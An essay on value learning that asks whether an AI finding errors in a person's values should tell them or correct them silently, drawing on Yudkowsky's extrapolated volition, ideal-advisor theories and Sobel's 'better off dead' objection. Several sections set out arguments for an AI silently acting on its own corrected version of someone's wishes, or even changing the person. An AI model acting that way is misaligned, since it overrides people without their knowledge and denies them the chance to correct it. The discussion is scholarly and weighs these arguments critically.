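# Should an AI that learns human values tell people about errors in those values, or correct them silently?

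## What it means for an AI to find an error in someone's values

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from what they say and do, and acts on that instead of pursuing a goal its programmers fixed in advance. People are often wrong about things that bear on what they want, so the system will sooner or later reach a conclusion about someone that they don't share, such as that one of their wishes rests on a false belief, or is one they would be glad to lose. It can then tell the person, ask them, silently act on a corrected version of their wishes, or leave the matter alone.

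### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives a small example of the problem. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks a helper for that box, but the helper knows the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky lists six things the helper could do, and they sort fairly well into the responses open to an AI.

| What the helper does | Kind of response | What Fred learns |
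|---|---|---|
| Advises Fred to ask for box B | Informing | That the helper thinks he guessed wrong |
| Opens both boxes and lets him look | Informing | Where the diamond is |
| Hands him box B | Overriding (acting against his stated wish) | That he got a box he didn't ask for |
| Destroys box A with a flamethrower | Overriding | That box A is gone |
| Quietly moves the diamond from B to A | Silent correction (acting on a corrected version of his wish without his knowing) | Nothing |
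| Lets him take box A and find it empty | Leaving alone | That he guessed wrong, after the fact |

Nothing on the list is a pure case of consulting, which would mean asking Fred to decide before doing anything. The advice comes closest, provided the helper then waits for his answer.

Fred ends up with the diamond in five of the six cases, assuming he takes the advice and settles for the surviving box. If only the diamond mattered, those five would be about equally good. Informing Fred differs from silently correcting him in what he knows afterwards, who makes the decision, and what happens if the helper is mistaken. The story rules out a mistake, because the helper knows where the diamond is.

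*Superintelligence 21*, a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of value learning, describes an AI that pursues a person's values as it currently best understands them, while remaining motivated to learn more about them. Such an AI might start with a probability distribution over the ways the world could be and, for each of those, another over which set of values is right. It acts while it is still unsure, so any "error" it finds in someone's values is a guess with a probability attached.

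Yudkowsky also gives four explanations of what would be wrong with just handing over box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably look back and wish he had picked B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known the relevant fact, that the diamond was in B. The four explanations agree about the boxes, but they can disagree in other cases. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, treats it as unhelpful to give pepperoni pizza to a vegetarian on the grounds that it would taste best to them. The pepperoni would pass a test of enjoyment at the first bite but fail a test of what the person was actually asking for.

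### Extrapolated volition and distance

Yudkowsky's word for what Fred wants in this fuller sense is *volition*, as opposed to his decision: Fred decides on A, but his volition is B. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the person they wish to be. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a homely case. A friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator has none, and you bring lemonade, because you imagine your friend knowing what you know about the refrigerator and you act on what that better-informed friend would say. Knowledge is only one direction in which to extrapolate. One can also imagine the friend having considered more arguments, or understanding themselves better and having more self-control. (The "coherent" in the title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to a larger proposal, that a very powerful AI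 should act on whatever the extrapolated volitions of all humanity agree on. The individual half is enough to raise the problem of telling or not telling.)

In the box example, the extrapolation is so slight that we skip over it and say Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and might become someone his present self wouldn't recognise. Yudkowsky measures this gap by *distance*, which depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. He marks three points on the scale.

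- At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation.
- At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious in hindsight.
- At long distance, their present self would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky means blankly incomprehensible here, as opposed to outrageous or annoying.

In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, though it would take a lot to convince Fred of this.

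Distance directly affects whether an AI should tell people about an error. If the extrapolated wish is a short distance away, the AI can explain it in a sentence and gains almost nothing by staying silent. At long distance, explaining may be impossible, but then the person can't check the AI's reasoning either, and can't tell an AI that has gone wrong from one that has gone right. The choice between telling and not telling matters most at medium distance. Yudkowsky thinks that humans helping their friends should generally stay at short distance, since we extrapolate badly and are too ready to meddle. He would let an AI go further, but would give distant extrapolations much more weight as warnings than as instructions to take a particular action.

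He has a separate term, *muddle*, for wishes that contradict themselves, and one of his cases suggests that telling someone about an error may not always settle the matter. Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty.

### Four things that could count as an error

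Fred's mistake about the boxes is a mistake of fact, and strictly speaking his values are in order. He wants a diamond, and he wants box A only because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. Arbital gives an everyday example in which someone asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article comparing extrapolated volition with older philosophical theories of the same type, explains how an AI might handle such cases. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's choices, then separates what they ultimately want from what they believe, which is the only difficult step. It then replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again to see what they would choose.

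Other people have preferences that are inconsistent whatever the facts are. Arbital describes somebody who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No ranking of the three toppings matches those choices. The entry suggests that one could still help by giving them whatever they'd pick with all three on offer, giving them the slice they would enjoy most, or letting them choose their own toppings and only making sure that the pizza is safe. It also suggests that a cleverer helper could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular, and fall back on the simpler methods if the answer depended on how this was explained. This helper never has to tell the person about the problem. Extrapolation in general uses a prediction in place of a conversation, which makes it easy to correct people's values silently.

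People can also have desires that they don't want to have. In an example from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they do it out of goodness of heart. If they could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind about the campaign. This is the clearest case of an error in someone's *values*, meaning a feature that they would disown if they understood how it arose. People disagree about whether an AI could reliably identify such an error.

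Finally, an apparent error may be an extrapolation artefact, which is a fault introduced by the AI's own method of working out someone's values rather than a fault in the person. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. The output would not be Fred's volition, even if someone labelled it that.

Real methods make less absurd mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may simply like vegetables more. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should find her a healthier ice cream. A common technique for learning from choices can't distinguish between these two cases. When people compare two courses of action, they weigh both the immediate rewards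 along the way (*r*) and the good they expect to follow from where each one leaves them (*V*). The technique assumes that they weigh only *r*. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this forward-looking way and the AI learns from enough comparisons between single steps, the reward it learns equals *V* plus a constant. The AI therefore mistakes the benefits Alice expects from eating vegetables for a liking for the vegetables themselves.

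They also built a toy model to see how much damage this does. An agent starts in a state worth 0, passes through a stepping stone worth −1 to the person, and reaches a goal worth some large amount *M*. It then returns to the start, where it typically has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the AI has learned all of this correctly, except that it assigns the stepping stone a reward of *M*/20. If *M* is large enough and the wait long enough, the best plan according to the rewards it has learned is to stay on the stepping stone forever. The person then loses 1 at every step, the worst average result the model allows. Nothing about the person needed correcting, but an assistant with this kind of error could easily hear Alice speak fondly of ice cream and conclude that she is mistaken.

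### Changing the model and changing the person

"Silent correction" covers two very different acts. An AI can change its own model of what a person wants and act on the new model, or it can change the person so that they come to want what the AI thinks they should. Moving the diamond is the first, milder act, because it leaves Fred's mind as it was. In the second, the helper would have to change Fred until he asked for box B without knowing why, or no longer minded an empty box.

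Both raise the question of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and the person doing it acts only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Someone who doesn't know about an act hasn't consented to it, so acting silently meets the second condition. The first is harder to judge. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information that the person has a right to have. But the entry also describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share of the money to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, and it's hard to say what freedom they have lost. The lemonade case seems to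 me to be like the father's, because your friend can see what is in the glass and send it back. Changing what your friend likes to drink, though, is about as clear an interference with autonomy as one could imagine.

Another reason to demand much more before changing the person is that mistakes are harder to detect. If an AI wrongly revises its model of Fred, the real Fred can still complain, and the AI can learn from his complaint. If it wrongly revises Fred himself, the new Fred will be satisfied with the change. That passes one of Yudkowsky's tests for having helped him, but he would be equally satisfied if the AI had made him long for an empty box. Arbital similarly argues that someone considering a pill that would make murder seem right to them shouldn't conclude that murder would be fine once they took it. So approval after the change can't justify the change. The justification has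 to come from the person as they were before it, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them.

The best candidate for silent correction is a desire that the person already wishes they didn't have. If Fred wants to be free of his hatred, removing it seems like a favour, but he would probably agree if asked, so the AI gains little by not asking. There is a case for silence only if Fred would refuse now and be grateful later, but the AI would have created that gratitude by changing his values.

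The type of error also affects how much paternalism a correction requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak paternalists, who will interfere with badly chosen means to a person's own ends, from strong paternalists, who will interfere with the ends too. A weak paternalist can make a motorist wear a seatbelt if the motorist really cares more about safety than convenience. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in their hair to being safe, only a strong paternalist can insist on a helmet. Correcting Fred's guess about the boxes requires only weak paternalism, but correcting the green-shoes campaigner may well require the strong kind, unless the campaigner's wish to act from good motives counts as the end they are failing to reach.

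### When the corrected values favour death

The hardest case is a person whose values, fully worked out, seem to favour their own death. The philosopher David Sobel objected to theories of idealised advice on the grounds that an idealised self who had known a perfect life might judge the actual person's life too limited to be worth continuing. This could describe two different situations, which a reader's comment below the Arbital entry separates. The commenter proposes giving the idealised self only the knowledge and skills the person could acquire with enough time and resources. That self would see the person as misinformed but able to improve their situation, and wouldn't recommend death unless the original person "already had suicidal tendencies".

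If the person already has suicidal thoughts, the AI has found out something true about them. They may know it themselves, and the questions are how to respond and whether they would disown the wish on a better day. If only the extrapolated version of the person favours death, the most likely explanation is a fault in the extrapolation, and the AI is what needs correcting. Telling the person that their deepest values favour their death would present a defect in the AI's method as a frightening discovery about them. Silently acting on that conclusion would be far worse.

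### Four positions

There are four main positions on what an AI should do when it suspects an error in someone's values. The first is that it should act on the corrected values and say nothing, since an explanation might hurt the person, or they might not understand or accept it, and the help is worth having even without one. The second is that it should tell the person what it suspects and why, then abide by their decision. The third, more cautious position is that it should wait until the person has agreed to the correction, either at the time or, for situations where they expect to be unable to judge, in advance. The fourth is that it should leave people's values alone because finding fault with them is not its job.

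## How a method for working out values could favour a person's death

All four positions start with an AI that suspects an error in a person's values. But if an AI works out what someone values and concludes that they would be better off dead, the error may well be in the AI's method. Philosophers noticed how this could happen while debating ideal advisor theories, ten years before Yudkowsky wrote about extrapolated volition. According to these theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for their actual self.

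### Railton's ideal advisor

People want things out of ignorance, and their wants often improve when they learn more. This is a problem for the simplest view, that whatever you want is good for you. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that his own desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would diminish if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Your good might instead be whatever you would want if you knew everything relevant, but this view has a problem too, because a fully informed person has different needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, point out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but a version of them who knows everything has no reason to.

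Several philosophers therefore asked what the informed self would recommend to the actual one. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, takes an actual person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows all the facts about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's place.

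Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, and that milk would make him worse. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, and how quickly they would help. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus gives the advice he does, so in principle the advice could be wrong. Railton describes in a footnote how this might happen. Giving someone so much knowledge may disturb the psychology we were trying to read, and A+ may be unable to set aside the desires that belong to his own improved situation. Railton calls this a measurement problem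 and compares it to the way that asking people about their preferences affects the preferences they express. But we have no independent way to check A+'s advice, since the theory identifies the relevant facts by what A+ would make of them.

### Better off dead

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that identifying a person's well-being with their fully informed preferences is unworkable. Part of his case is about how the advisor, the person's fully informed self, would get its information. He thinks a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave them unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible advisor would therefore live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Some of those lives would presumably be far better than the one the actual person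 leads.

His fourth objection follows from this. An advisor that had experienced a far better life might conclude that the actual person is so limited that they would be better off dead.

An advisor could also recommend death for good reasons, and Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that death may sometimes be of value to someone. They take Sobel's worry to be about bias. By analogy, if an accident left us with severe mental damage, we might be unable to judge our own life objectively because it would be so much harder than the life we had before. This is close to the worst form of Railton's measurement problem. Comparing the two lives shows how far well-being has fallen (its *relative* level), but whether the later life is worth living depends on the *absolute* level, which can still be good after a very large fall.

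Gwern leaves this objection out of *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, as weak, tangential and obviously anthropomorphic. Software doesn't have to feel contempt for anyone. But if a method starts from an accurate model of how a person decides, the model will include that person's habit of comparing things with what they are used to. Designers could choose a method that is less like a person, but it would then be harder to explain why its output counts as what the person would want.

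### Defining a person's good and finding it out

Muehlhauser and Williamson think the objection applies equally to extrapolated volition, since an AI that extrapolated someone's wishes might find that the extrapolated version of that person endorsed killing the original. But they draw a distinction that makes this result less damaging. Ideal advisor theorists are usually trying to *define* what is good for a person, so their account has to give a plausible answer in every case, and one absurd answer could refute it. Extrapolated volition is a technique an AI can use to *find out* what is good for a person with reasonable accuracy, so it can still be useful if some of its answers are wrong.

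A commenter on Gwern's post quotes an analogy by the philosopher David Enoch. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter. On the finding-out view, a person's good is like the time and the extrapolation is like the watch, so a verdict in favour of death could be a wrong reading.

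Gwern goes further and rejects the requirement that the advisor must never err, on which he thinks most of Sobel's argument depends. He cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who defends imperfect comparisons between lives by pointing out that we can't compare ice cream flavours perfectly either. This seems right for most of what an AI would need to learn about someone. If it wrongly decides that you prefer vanilla, you can complain and it can try again. The argument is much less reassuring when the AI concludes that you would be better off dead, because you couldn't correct the mistake once it had acted. The finding-out view therefore saves the theory but requires that nobody act on such a conclusion without knowing how the method reached it.

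Muehlhauser and Williamson also consider a method inspired by Bostrom's work, in which an AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade with one another. This deals with three of Sobel's objections, because voting settles disagreements between the versions and no single advisor has to live many lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson are less sure that it deals with the fourth, because voting can't correct a bias that all the voters share. If every version far surpasses the actual person, they may all look down on that person's life.

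### Gains and losses from a high reference point

In a comment below the article, Yudkowsky says he suspects that the fourth objection stems from the way people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position. This is a central idea in prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually make choices. A loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. An advisor with a magnificent existence would see an ordinary human life as a huge loss compared with its own.

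He argues that designers would have to remove this way of judging anyway, because experimenters can exploit it to give people circular preferences, and an AI needs consistent values to plan coherently. Any method that gets usable values out of messy human choices must therefore already convert gains and losses into values for the outcomes themselves. Avoiding Sobel's conclusion would be a by-product. Yudkowsky would then combine the consistent values with an accurate model of the original person, so that the AI predicts how that person would experience something rather than assuming they would react as the idealised self would. The person's present life would no longer count as a loss, and improvements to it would count as the large, joyful gains they would be for that person.

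A hypothetical example shows what this diagnosis depends on. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 10 to the person living it and death is worth 0. An advisor scores outcomes by their distance from a reference point and counts losses double.

| Reference point | Score of the ordinary life | Score of death, measured from the same point | Score of death, if treated as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2 | −16 | 0 |
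| 100 | −180 | −200 | 0 |

From a reference point of 8, the life, worth 10, is a gain of 2. From 100, it is a loss of 90, which becomes 180 because losses count double. Death then looks better only if the advisor scores it as a neutral 0, perhaps on the grounds that a dead person isn't there to lose anything. If the advisor measures death from 100 too, it is a loss of 100, which doubles to 200, so the life still scores better.

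The same holds for any other numbers. As long as better outcomes always get higher scores, two outcomes measured from the same reference point stay in the same order, however high that point is and however heavily losses weigh. The doubling of losses doesn't cause the reversal in the table either, since a loss of 90 is below 0 even before it is doubled. Doubling matters by itself only when a life moves above and below the reference point. For example, if half of a person's days are worth 14 and half are worth 4, the average is 9. From a reference point of 8, the good days are gains of 6 and the bad days are losses of 4, which double to 8. The life then scores an average of −1 per day, although its average worth is above the reference point. Even this life would score higher than death if the advisor also measured death from 8.

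Loss aversion alone isn't enough to make the advisor favour death. Yudkowsky's diagnosis also needs the advisor to compare the person's life, but not their death, with its own existence. That mistake is believable, because the accident victim in the analogy can remember life before the accident but has no experience of being dead. However, Railton's advisor is supposed to be free of cognitive error, and an advisor that judged life and death by different standards would hardly qualify. Sobel's defender would have to say that treating death as neutral is a considered view rather than a mistake.

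The diagnosis also assumes that the ordinary life is worth more than death once the reference point is removed. But the idealised self may have changed its standards as well as its reference point. After several lifetimes of great scientific work, for example, it might think that a life without any such work is worth −5 to whoever lives it. Converting gains and losses into outcomes would preserve that judgement, so the repair would not change the verdict. Yudkowsky's model of the original person would help somewhat, because the AI could see that the person enjoys their life, but the idealised self might reply that enjoyment isn't what makes a life worth living.

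### Raising the person up, or idealising them less

Another reader of the article thinks Sobel is confused about what the idealised self would want. If the idealised self's existence is so much better than ours, its obvious advice would be to raise us to its level. The AI should be able to do this, because it already did it once when it created the idealised self.

This reply runs into difficulty if the advisor still measures everything from 100 and treats death as neutral. A life raised to 100 scores 0, which only ties with death. A life raised from 10 to 60 scores below 0 and loses to death, even though the improvement would be wonderful for the person living it. The advisor will reliably prefer improvement only if it stops treating death as neutral, and then it no longer recommends death in the first place. It's also much easier to predict what an enhanced person would think than to enhance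 a living one. Even if an AI could do both, it should ask people before changing them that much. Still, the reply exposes an oddity in the original story, where the advisor compares a limited life only with death and leaves out most of the options that a well-meaning friend would think of.

The other obvious repair is to idealise less. In the Arbital comment described earlier, a reader suggested limiting the idealised self to what the person could attain. Norlin (1995), in a review of work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, similarly suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Sobel's own paper contains a good reason for this restraint. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, the limitations that idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If you remove enough of them, the advisor may no longer value things in a recognisably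 human way.

A less idealised advisor would have a lower reference point, so its verdicts would be less extreme, but the fault would remain. If the best life the person could attain is worth 30, their present life of 10 becomes a loss of 20, which doubles to 40, and a neutral death still scores higher. In the accident analogy, the victim's better life was clearly attainable because they used to live it, so limiting idealisation to what a person could attain would help least with people who have lost a great deal.

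Another suggestion in the discussion is to agree the criteria with the actual person beforehand. One commenter would score simulated lives on a weighted mix of factors such as longevity, happiness and influence, then let the person pick an acceptable life from the top of the list. This prevents an advisor from applying its own standards. Another commenter objects that an idealised self is *supposed* to judge things in ways we might now reject, and that we wouldn't need an idealised self if we already had well-defined criteria. Both have a point, and they disagree mainly about how much authority the idealised self should have.

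### Whether the idealised self has any authority over the actual one

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes an ideal many of us have of a bird's-eye view of every life open to us. She doubts that someone with this view could tell us what is good for us. As Norlin summarises her argument, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Consider someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To grasp how much this hurts, her advisor, an imagined better-informed version of herself, must feel for the friends. But if she lacks that empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to.

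Rosati also thinks that the advisor may be impossible. She argues that it would have to appreciate both a sympathetic life and a stubbornly obtuse one fully to choose between them, and that a mind adaptable enough to do this would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that she has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine.

Rosati's doubts about authority are more useful here, though according to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, she accepts that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers her by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. If the tactless friend wished she were kinder, for instance, she would have a reason to listen. These conditions allow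 quite a lot of unwelcome advice, but they count against the verdict in Sobel's story. People usually wonder what they would want if they knew more because they are trying to work out how to live, and "Your life is poor compared with mine" doesn't address that concern.

Shemmer adds that the advisor needs some standard for turning its own wishes into wishes for somebody else. If it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for you, you would conclude that it had a perverse desire to see you suffer, not that hard work was good for you. Defining the advisor as benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote a person's well-being, which the theory was trying to define.

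He proposes instead that an advisor should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. The person needn't understand the justification, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could. In practice, the advice has to serve an aim the person has or should have, and rest on information that others could check. If you want to pass an exam and the informed self knows that your way of studying will make you fail, its advice to study differently meets this condition. "I have lived better lives than yours, and yours isn't worth continuing" doesn't, because it appeals to experiences that nobody else can examine and serves no aim of yours.

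This condition can rule out advice that seems good. Shemmer imagines a man who hates gay people, and whose informed self loses this hatred after two weeks on an island with a gay person. Most of us think the man himself would be better off without it. But he would conclude that his informed self had gone out of his mind, and no evidence available to him would show otherwise, so the condition rules out his informed self's advice. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either this kind of theory or some of our intuitions about well-being.

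The problem of authority is still open. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang thinks that if idealised David recommends the festival only because he has become a fan of music, actual David, who may feel nothing for music, has no reason to go. That seems too strict, since plenty of people discover they love something by trying it. But David can try the festival on his advisor's word and leave if he's bored, whereas nobody can try out death, so an advisor whose authority is in doubt has to meet a much higher standard when recommending it.

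Yudkowsky reaches a similar position with a different argument. He observes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather the AI judge possible futures by his present values, including futures in which he has new desires. The same rule would stop a self with perfect experiences from imposing its standards on the person it came from.

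### Faults in the method and flaws in the person

If the method favours a person's death only because of an error in how it extrapolates their values, the AI has learned nothing about the person that it could disclose. It should report the error to its designers, who can repair the method. The repair matters for other judgements too, because an advisor that undervalues a whole life by comparing it with a better one will probably also undervalue parts of lives, such as an unremarkable job or a modest friendship. Those errors are much harder to notice than a recommendation of death, and the method may be making them about everyone it serves.

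The numerical example also suggests that the AI can check the method by moving the reference point, scoring death from the same point as everything else, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer changes while the facts about the person stay the same, the method is at fault. An unchanged answer proves less, because the check would not detect new standards in the idealised self. The AI would still have to ask whether the verdict depends on anything the actual person cares about and could examine.

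Sometimes the reference point is the person's own. Someone who has suffered a great loss may measure every day against the life they had before, and feel that nothing now is worth having. They might reject this way of judging if they saw how it worked. If so, it is an error in their values, and the AI has to decide whether to tell them. They may also need support urgently, whatever the AI concludes about their values. To explain the error, the AI would need to say only that a comparison with the past may be distorting how they see the present, and not that their values favour their death.

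## The case for correcting the error without telling

Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, and you knock it out of their hand. You have stopped them, but you haven't really overridden them, because they wanted water. The argument for silent correction starts from cases like this. If you think you did the right thing, you accept that a person's choice can conflict with the wish behind it, and that a helper should sometimes act on the wish without asking first.

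Arbital uses its poisoned orange juice example as a test that any account of helping has to pass. Even if extrapolated volition proved hopeless and we needed an entirely different account, the new one still shouldn't have us hand people juice they don't know is poisoned.

An AI that only did as people asked would fairly often fail to serve their informed wishes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people have preferences for things that harm them, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had a life of misfortune may more easily accept going without. An AI that gave such people only what they asked for would give them very little. To serve their informed wishes, an AI would need a way to detect when people lack information. In an example from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Alice makes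 a decision without knowing about Charlie's allergy. Bob, who knows about the allergy, can sensibly infer from her decision that she doesn't.

It's less clear how far the bleach case generalises. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Their mistake has the same structure as the bleach drinker's, but smoking does its damage over years, so there is plenty of time to talk to them about it. More fundamentally, Loynd (2007) doubts that an AI can separate people's goals from their beliefs, because most goals contain further beliefs, and stripping those away eventually leaves only raw biological drives. Thirst is close to a raw drive, so the bleach case is close to the easiest of these cases.

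### Reasons to leave out the explanation

The simplest reason for an AI to correct an error without telling the person is that there isn't time. This justifies only a short silence, because the AI can explain afterward. If it knocks a harmful drink out of someone's hand, for example, it can then tell them what was in the glass.

Some explanations would fail no matter how much time there was to give them. Parents don't wait for a toddler to understand electricity before moving them away from a socket. Adults can understand a correct explanation and still reject it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was such a good idea if it led there. He thinks that something about even a very good future is guaranteed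 to horrify us, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Arbital makes the same point with ancient Greeks who work out their own extrapolated values and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. They would be tempted to override the result, and would be wrong to do so. Many fifteen-year-olds would likewise veto the adults they are going to become.

Explaining the error might also do harm. Yudkowsky wants an AI that will "shut up and help". He guesses that if an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated volition argued with us, or even displayed its reasoning, it would hurt us. One reason is that people who argue with their own extrapolated volition are resisting conclusions they would otherwise have reached, and will invent rationalisations against a good answer. If the AI tells Fred that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, for example, Fred may spend the next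 year building a case for hating Steve. Yudkowsky's other reason is that people should invent their own philosophies. If they get used to asking the AI instead, then one day it will look into their minds for a way to answer some question and find only the habit of asking the AI.

Arbital also warns that the futures such an AI simulates could contain things that hack the mind of anyone who looks at them.

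These arguments have some force for deep questions about how to live, and Yudkowsky offers his as a guess about humanity as a whole. They have very little force for ordinary mistakes, because hearing that a glass contains bleach doesn't harm anyone's philosophical development.

### Stopping and steering

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf without telling them needs some limits. As one such limit, Yudkowsky proposes in the same essay that our distant future selves should have a strong power to say "stop" and a much weaker power to say "do this". If there were an 80% chance that they will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons none of us can understand now, he thinks that would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

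He explains the difference by how many possible futures each kind of action rules out. To prevent something, the AI only has to rule out a small share of them, but to make a specific thing happen, it has to push people into a small share and rule out the rest. A person therefore loses one option if the AI wrongly prevents something, but may lose all but one if it wrongly steers them.

Distance isn't the only thing that should make an AI more hesitant. Yudkowsky names two others, and explains both with bananas.

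*Spread* means that the extrapolation doesn't settle on one answer. There might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on unpredictable events. If the AI silently gets you one, it will be wrong 70% of the time.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with Fred and the empty box. If you got a banana, you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get one, you would complain indignantly that you wanted one. Waiting for more information can reduce spread, but it may not reduce muddle, because whatever the AI does will be wrong by one of your own standards.

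Spread (uncertainty about what people would want) and muddle (contradictions in what they would want) weaken the AI's justification for steering people toward an outcome much faster than its justification for preventing one. An AI that can't tell whether to give you a banana can still prevent somebody from throwing out all the bananas, which leaves the decision to you. Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open wherever it can't predict what people will decide. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI shouldn't guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

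He has doubts about the rule himself. Later in the essay he moves it from the AI's starting design to a list of optional features for a pleasant future, because the rule might make the first design too hard to replace with a better one. That is a reason to let humanity rewrite the AI easily, but it doesn't seem to justify the AI being bolder with any particular person.

If anything, an AI correcting one person should be more cautious than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky is writing about wishes most of humanity would agree on, and he thinks it might be possible to predict some of these much more reliably than one person's. An AI that works out what Fred alone would want can't rely on billions of other people to average out its errors.

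### A wish to die

The rule treats causing a death very differently from preventing one. Causing a death is the most extreme form of steering because it closes off every other future the person might have had, while preventing one leaves nearly all of those futures open, including the ones in which they change their mind. Describing death as a way to "stop" someone's suffering doesn't get round the rule, because the rule depends on how many futures are left afterwards.

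A person's wish to die is muddled if they also want somebody to help them live, and it has a lot of spread if they might well feel differently next month. Either is a powerful reason not to help bring about the death, and hardly any reason not to keep the person safe. If only the extrapolated version of the person favours death, as in Sobel's objection, the conclusion is also distant, which weakens it further.

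The permission to prevent a death covers only interrupting a crisis. An AI that took control of someone's life for years to keep them alive would be steering them. The permission doesn't require secrecy either, since the AI can openly tell the person that it thinks they are in danger and help them reach emergency services or someone who can support them. The rule is also little help with a settled decision that someone has made and would still make with full information, such as a dying patient's refusal of further treatment, because limits on extrapolation don't apply where no extrapolation is involved.

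### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky is much stricter with human helpers, who should generally stop where a friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls these exceptions dangerous.

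Yudkowsky then imagines giving Fred a genie. Fred makes a dangerous wish, and the genie tries to explain the danger. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey, so it grants the wish. Yudkowsky doesn't think giving Fred this genie helped him, and sees little moral difference between murdering someone with a genie and murdering them with a bullet. He concludes that humans and genies need different precautions.

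A friend who backs down usually leaves Fred in whatever danger he was already in, but a genie that backs down creates the danger by granting his wish. That seems a good reason for a very powerful AI to refuse some requests even when the person insists. But the genie in the story is open with Fred, and has explained itself so persistently that he is sick of hearing about it. Yudkowsky objects that it then obeys him. The story therefore supports open refusal, which is a form of overriding, but not silent correction.

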